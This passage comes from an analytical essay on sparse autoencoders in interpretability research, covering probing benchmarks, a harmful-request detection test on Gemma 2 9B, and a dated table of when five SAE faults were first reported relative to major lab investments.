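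Kantamneni and colleagues mentioned imperfect reconstruction as a possible handicap but did not trace the result to any of the five faults. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, several of which were meant to repair known faults. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Better scores for reconstruction and sparsity had brought little progress in probing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concluded that reconstruction loss might be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

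The study also helps explain earlier optimism. In 2024 an Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it took each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. On a sample of 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that using these highest values raised the share of tasks SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to weigh most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger method to compare them with.

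SAEs did help uncover mistakes in the data. One latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe could also find the suspicious sentences, but the latent was right more often on the mislabelled ones, probably because it had not been trained on the wrong labels.

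### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on one safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (texts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

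An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the harder test. A probe with a single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. A probe with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These scored about 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the harder test. With the SAE that had further chat training, the drop was 0.039. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. This links the failure to reconstruction error, a known fault, but does not show how much of the gap the error explains.

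Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. Important directions might be missing from the dictionary, or its latents might represent the right concepts badly. The SAE might also represent misleading clues as well as it represents useful ones, so a probe limited to a few latents could choose those for the misleading clues. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have difficulty with it. They listed absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but did not measure it in this experiment.

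The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the final test, so the ordinary probe benefited from corrections that SAEs had helped the team make. The team thought it could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

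### What Google DeepMind gave up

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In its March 2025 post, the team said it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority, at least in the short term. It planned to study what differs between models, how deception works in models built to show it, and how models that reason at length reach their answers.

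Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone would not have been enough for this change. They also cited the work of Kantamneni's and Wu's groups, the earlier failure at unlearning, and the shortage of convincing successes. They thought researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs, because that investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the field.

They planned to keep using SAEs to explore data and investigate puzzling model behaviour, and did not rule out returning to SAE research. They still saw value in work on the methods' basic flaws, and thought Matryoshka SAEs were an encouraging step against absorption. The company's release of Gemma Scope 2 that December was consistent with keeping SAEs as a tool.

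Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, agreed in the discussion that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds. He had never thought interpretability needed to be so exact. He thought SAEs were most useful for controlling what a model relies on when the labelled data for other methods is unavailable. In his own work, a classifier of people's biographies had learned to rely on gender, and his team had used SAE latents to remove this influence without any labels for gender. He acknowledged that deleting certain words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he expected. Another commenter asked whether this lack of labels would arise in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting them.

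Another reader thought the test measured the wrong thing. A linear probe is trained to detect harmful intent as people define it, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE could represent the model's concept correctly and still do worse than the probe when scored against human labels. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

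### The verdict in 2026

The steering result has since become less clear-cut. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they called a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They reported that SAEs could perform almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure chose and labelled the latents. In the original test, LoRA had scored 0.615 and SAEs only 0.165, so this would be a large improvement, although still well below the original score for prompting.

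This supports Wu and colleagues' complaint about labels and suggests that Gemma Scope's dictionaries were better for steering than the first results implied. But the procedure gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which was finding concepts without labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents chosen only by the interpretability-based parts of their procedure had surprisingly strong effects that matched the latents' labels. Contrary to an earlier study, they saw signs that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. If this is confirmed, SAEs meant for steering could use a weaker sparsity penalty, which would also reduce the pressure towards absorption.

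## Were the warnings visible before the major investment?

Researchers had described four of the five faults in print by the day the SAE boom began, and all five before any laboratory announced a production-scale run. Most descriptions were passing remarks, results from small models, or accounts of problems the researchers expected to fix. Whether the warnings were visible therefore depends on what counts as a warning and which investment is meant.

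### Dates and lead times

The table gives the earliest public date for each fault at each grade. The three numbers after each date are the months between it and the three investment thresholds, in this order: 4 October 2023, when many independent researchers began to take up SAEs; 21 May 2024, when Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet; and 31 July 2024, when DeepMind released Gemma Scope. A plus sign means the report came before the threshold, and a minus sign means it came after. Dates known only to the month are treated as the 15th, and "mid-2024" is treated as 1 July.

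| Fault | Observed | Measured | Named | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Dec 2022 (+10, +17, +20) | 4 Oct 2023 (0, +8, +10) | Dec 2022 (+10, +17, +20) | Feb 2024, in part (−4, +3, +5) |
| Worse model loss | 4 Oct 2023 (0, +8, +10) | 4 Oct 2023 (0, +8, +10) | Feb 2024, one cause (−4, +3, +5) | Feb 2024, in part (−4, +3, +5) |
| Feature splitting | 4 Oct 2023 (0, +8, +10) | Mid-2024 (−9, −1, +1) | 4 Oct 2023 (0, +8, +10) | Still disputed |
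| Feature absorption | 4 Oct 2023, probably (0, +8, +10) | 22 Sep 2024 (−12, −4, −2) | 22 Sep 2024 (−12, −4, −2) | 7 Oct 2024 (−12, −5, −2) |
| Dark matter | 29 Mar 2024 (−6, +2, +4) | 29 Mar 2024 (−6, +2, +4) | Oct 2024 (−12, −5, −2) | Still disputed |

Some of these dates involve a choice. The Conjecture researchers counted dead latents in December 2022 but found them only in artificial data, not in their language model, so the "measured" column uses the first count that found some in a language model. The rise in loss never got a name, so its entry dates the terms "feature suppression" and "shrinkage", which describe one of its causes. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues followed a few examples of splitting through several dictionaries, but nobody measured it across a whole dictionary until the stitching experiments. The date for "dark matter" is when the term took on the meaning used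 here, three months after Chris Olah used it for rare features that nobody had found.

Whether the warning about absorption came before the major investment depends on whether an observation is enough or the fault had to be named. Bricken and colleagues described the gap at the Arabic prefix "al-" on 4 October 2023, 230 days before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper and 301 days before Gemma Scope. *A is for Absorption* named and measured the fault on 22 September 2024, 124 days after the Sonnet paper and 53 days after Gemma Scope. The toy models that explained it followed on 7 October 2024.

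The next table counts how many of the five faults had reached each grade by each threshold, including reports published on the day itself.

| Grade | By 4 October 2023 | By 21 May 2024 | By 31 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Measured | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Named | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Explained, at least in part | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of grade changes the number of faults more than the choice of threshold does. Using the latest threshold instead of the earliest adds at most two faults to any row, while using "explained" instead of "observed" removes at least three from every column.

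The first column also depends on a coincidence of dates, because three of its four observations appeared in the paper whose publication defines the threshold. A newcomer who read that paper before starting work could have known about them, but people who began in June 2023 could not. The only clear report of any of the five faults available to them was on dead latents in artificial data, and it described them as a useful signal.

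### What a reader could find in October 2023

Bricken and colleagues reported the faults in the main text of their paper. They described dead latents and resampling in their account of the method, gave splitting its own section, and mentioned the "al-" gap in their first worked example. They said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their latents explained, and they offered their loss figures as a partial answer.

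They also reported a problem with weak activations. When the Arabic-script latent was strongly active, 98% of the tokens it fired on were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. More generally, their explanations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. They wrote that this might be because the latents were slightly wrong, for example by pointing at a small angle to the features they should have represented.

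However, they presented splitting in a way that was likely to reassure readers about SAEs. Under the heading "Features which seemed like Bugs", they used it to explain two oddities, one of which was latents that fire on every instance of a single token.

The group's list of future work shows which problems it thought most important. The seven topics are scaling SAEs up, predicting how they scale, recognising good features, analysing large numbers of features, improving the algorithm, applying the method to attention layers, and the theory of superposition. None of the five faults has its own topic, although the group suggested alternatives to the L1 penalty under improving the algorithm. Under recognising good features, it said it was to some extent "wandering in the dark" because it had no systematic way to tell whether its latents were any good.

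### The cost warning

The most prominent early warning, at the end of *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, was that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them had. This concern followed from the tentative estimate of 100,000 features in activations only 256 numbers wide. An SAE of that size has about 51 million weights (2 × 256 × 100,000), while one layer of a standard language model of the same width has about 0.8 million (12 × 256²). Training the SAE would therefore take roughly 65 times as much computing per token as training the layer it describes.

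The Conjecture researchers concluded that the work might be useless for the most capable models, especially if people wanted to interpret a model repeatedly during its training. They found it increasingly attractive to build models without superposition instead. But they did not recommend stopping, because further work would show how high the cost really was. They also thought training dictionaries almost as large as practically possible would probably not take a major engineering effort.

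Bricken and colleagues repeated the warning ten months later, with a different calculation. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would have 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or 20 billion in total. Many features would also be rare, so the SAE might have to be trained on much of the model's training text. They concluded that the SAE could cost more to train than the model.

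They were still optimistic. They wrote that if the main obstacle was now engineering and scale, leading AI companies were good at solving that kind of problem. By then they had also given up on building models without superposition, which the Conjecture post had suggested as the alternative. A reader who took the cost warning seriously in October 2023 therefore had fewer other options than a reader in December 2022.

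Lee Sharkey later wrote a retrospective under the Conjecture post. It is undated, but it mentions both 2023 papers and was probably part of the forum's review of 2022 posts, whose results came out on 2 February 2024. He regretted giving a specific number of features, and thought leaving out either the number or all the language-model results might have prevented the misunderstanding. He did not withdraw the concern about cost, but that warning was based on the number, and he now strongly suspected that the SAEs that produced it were undertrained.

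He knew SAEs well and expected them to remain a central method for the foreseeable future, though he joked that the future was not very foreseeable. He also thought that they probably didn't find the features that mattered most to how a network works, and that their latents were "probably too granular". SAEs didn't summarize how latents interact, and existing ones handled attention layers poorly. He and his collaborators were working on all these problems, so evidently people could invest in SAEs while believing they had serious faults.

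The warning about compute has so far not come true in its original form. The first Gemma Scope took much less compute than training Gemma 2 9B, partly because most of its dictionaries were far smaller than the 2022 estimate implied. A dictionary with 131,000 latents for that model has roughly five times as many weights as one of the model's layers, while the estimate implied 65 times as many.

### How people read the reports of early 2024

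Several more reports appeared between October 2023 and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. In February 2024 notes, the Anthropic team that later published that paper reported that rarely firing latents took up most of the capacity of very wide SAEs and were a barrier to making them larger.

The notes carried little weight as a formal warning, since Anthropic asked readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. But they were unusually informative for specialists. Ghost gradients, for instance, had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in the first experiments on larger ones. A careful reader could have learned that a fix tested on a small model might not work on a large one.

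Other researchers openly asked whether the whole approach was sound. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom noted that the 2023 papers had led many more people to train SAEs. They listed three possible responses to SAE errors, the first of which was "Should we stop using SAEs?" The others were to train them differently or to solve specific technical problems. They recommended only a modest change, training on longer passages, which they called low-hanging fruit.

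The argument that sparsity rewards combinations of features had a similar reception. One commenter on *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* called it a very good explanation, then proposed a fix in which researchers would train one SAE, freeze it, and train another on what the first had missed. A second commenter agreed that accuracy and sparsity were not what researchers most fundamentally cared about, but hoped that they might still give "enough of a foothold in practice". A month later, the first report of structured errors also described the problem as a clear target for better methods.

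Forum votes give a rough idea of how many people saw these posts. The post on combinations has 76 points and the one on structured errors has 108. As a reference point, a July 2023 post announcing more than 600 monosemantic features has 58, and the comparison with Anthropic's dictionaries has 136. The totals include later votes, but they don't suggest that readers ignored criticism. By 21 May 2024, two posts and two comments had linked to the argument about combinations. One of the comments was under the announcement of Neuronpedia as a research platform, where newcomers to SAEs were likely to see it.

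### What the early reports could not show

The early reports are weaker warnings about large models because they were based on small ones. The Conjecture model had six layers, and the main model in Bricken's study had one. Other researchers studied Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it took little compute to train for a long time, probably had fewer features, and made the effects of latents easy to calculate. They acknowledged that this last advantage might make their results less likely to hold in models with more layers.

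That caveat applied to the faults as well as the successes. In the one-layer study, 4% of the latents in the main dictionary were dead, which gave no reason to expect the 65% that Anthropic later reported for its dictionary with 34 million latents. Someone could also have expected faults caused by a small budget to shrink with a larger one, and the evidence at the time did not settle the question.

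Templeton and colleagues had some grounds for optimism. They found that training loss fell steadily and predictably as they used more compute to train an SAE, and that SAEs with a low loss tended to be interpretable and have fewer dead latents. But they described the loss as only a proxy for their real goal, and had little confidence that it was the best one. They also reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could have been unexplained.

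Anthropic's researchers asked whether SAEs might fail on large models for a fundamental reason rather than only an engineering one. They tested this by training SAEs on a large model, and many of the resulting latents were abstract and worked across languages. In June, Anthropic (2024) described the model as several orders of magnitude larger than the one from October 2023 and discussed the technical challenges of working at that scale. Finding interpretable latents in a model that large removed one serious doubt about SAEs. It did not show how often each latent failed to activate when it should have, and nobody had yet published a way to measure that.

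None of the early reports showed that a fault was fatal. Until 2025, researchers seldom tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and even the poor result on OthelloGPT in March 2024 mostly led to suggestions for improving the SAE. By May 2024, researchers had published reports of defects and repairs for several of them, but almost no evidence about whether the remaining defects would make SAEs useless for a particular task.

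### Hindsight

The five faults in the table were chosen because later researchers found them important. Looking only at when each was first reported makes early researchers seem better at predicting problems than they were. A fairer test is to start with what people worried about in October 2023 and compare those worries with what happened.

The record is mixed on that test. Cost was the most prominent worry, and so far it has not stopped anyone from training large SAEs. Bricken and colleagues also worried that people would have to rely on AI to interpret millions of latents, and that attention layers would need different treatment. These may still be real problems, but they are not among the five faults. The researchers gave a few sentences to the gap at "al-", which may have been the first sign of absorption. They interpreted it as several latents sharing a function, though a later reader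 may see a defect. Without this example, the counts in the "observed" row would fall from 4, 5 and 5 to 3, 4 and 4.

Critics at the time did not always address the faults that later became prominent. After the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomed the result but questioned naming latents after the texts that activate them most strongly. It argued that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". A reader who checked each latent's weak activations for such false positives could still have overlooked absorption, which causes latents to miss cases they should detect.

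Some early warnings also look weaker now. In later tests with more realistic noise, SAE errors differed much less from random errors, and researchers still disagree about how much feature splitting comes from combinations of features. A reader in March 2024 could reasonably have doubted these reports.

### Decisions made before publication

The team decided to scale up sparse autoencoders before it published the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Bricken and colleagues already had preliminary results from larger models when they published in October 2023, and scaling up was a priority for the team from then on. The February notes mention further experiments on larger models. The version of Sonnet that the team studied was released on 4 March 2024, eleven weeks before the paper. Anthropic had access to the model before its release, so the final autoencoder training runs may have started before or after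 that date.

If the second threshold were moved back to 4 March, the report of structured errors would fall after it, and the counts in that column would be 4 faults observed, 2 measured, 3 named and 2 partly explained. If it were moved back to October 2023, the counts would match those in the first column, with no fault explained.

Anthropic's researchers did not depend on the public record, so an earlier decision date does not mean that the company was less well informed. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan wrote the February note on dying latents and also co-wrote the May paper. Anthropic's team had measured the rise in loss and named splitting in its own experiments. It knew about these faults by the dates in the table at the latest, and may have known months before.

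The other two laboratories also knew about some of the faults when they published. OpenAI's researchers had worked on dead latents and the harm caused by reconstruction error, and DeepMind's had worked on shrinkage.

### Tools and people that came with adoption

Adoption made some of the later discoveries possible. *A is for Absorption* needed hundreds of comparable SAEs, which Gemma Scope provided. Engels and colleagues relied mostly on the same collection to study dark matter, and the first test for structured errors used the SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released for GPT-2. These researchers could hardly have published the same measurements before the investment that produced those SAEs, so the minus signs in the table are poor evidence that anyone had overlooked something obvious.

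Reports of faults would also have increased after the boom because more people were looking, even if the faults had been equally easy to find throughout. Suppose each researcher had the same chance of finding a fault each month, and the number of researchers grew tenfold in October 2023. Over equal periods before and after that date, about ten of every eleven findings would come after it.

Anthropic's team could have looked for signs of absorption in 2023, so a lack of tools does not fully explain why it went unnoticed. The team had six dictionaries, from 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the same model with the same penalty, and a simple automatic test for Arabic script. With these it could have checked whether the main Arabic latent missed more Arabic text as the dictionary grew. An increase would have been a warning, although further experiments would have been needed to distinguish absorption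 from ordinary splitting. Outsiders could browse the latents online, but a systematic comparison would have been harder for them.

### Visible to whom?

The laboratories' own researchers had found or studied dead latents, worse loss and splitting before the large releases, and wrote about them openly. Structured error was also public before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, although perhaps not before the final training runs began. Researchers had seen absorption only as an isolated gap in a latent, and nobody had yet recognised it as a general problem.

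An independent researcher starting in the autumn of 2023 could have learned about the same three faults by reading one long paper closely. The paper described them as training difficulties, incomplete coverage and a choice of resolution. It also suggested that splitting might be a defect of SAEs, but favoured another explanation. By March 2024, a reader of the forums could have found much stronger doubts, including about whether to stop using SAEs altogether.

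The warnings were harder for people outside this small community to find and understand. Many were in forum comments, informal laboratory notes and the middle sections of technical papers, and understanding them required knowing how an SAE is trained. Someone who downloaded Gemma Scope on its first day could have looked up dead latents, shrinkage and splitting by name. They would have had to wait until late September to learn why a latent that looked right might miss some of its cases, unless they noticed the gaps themselves.
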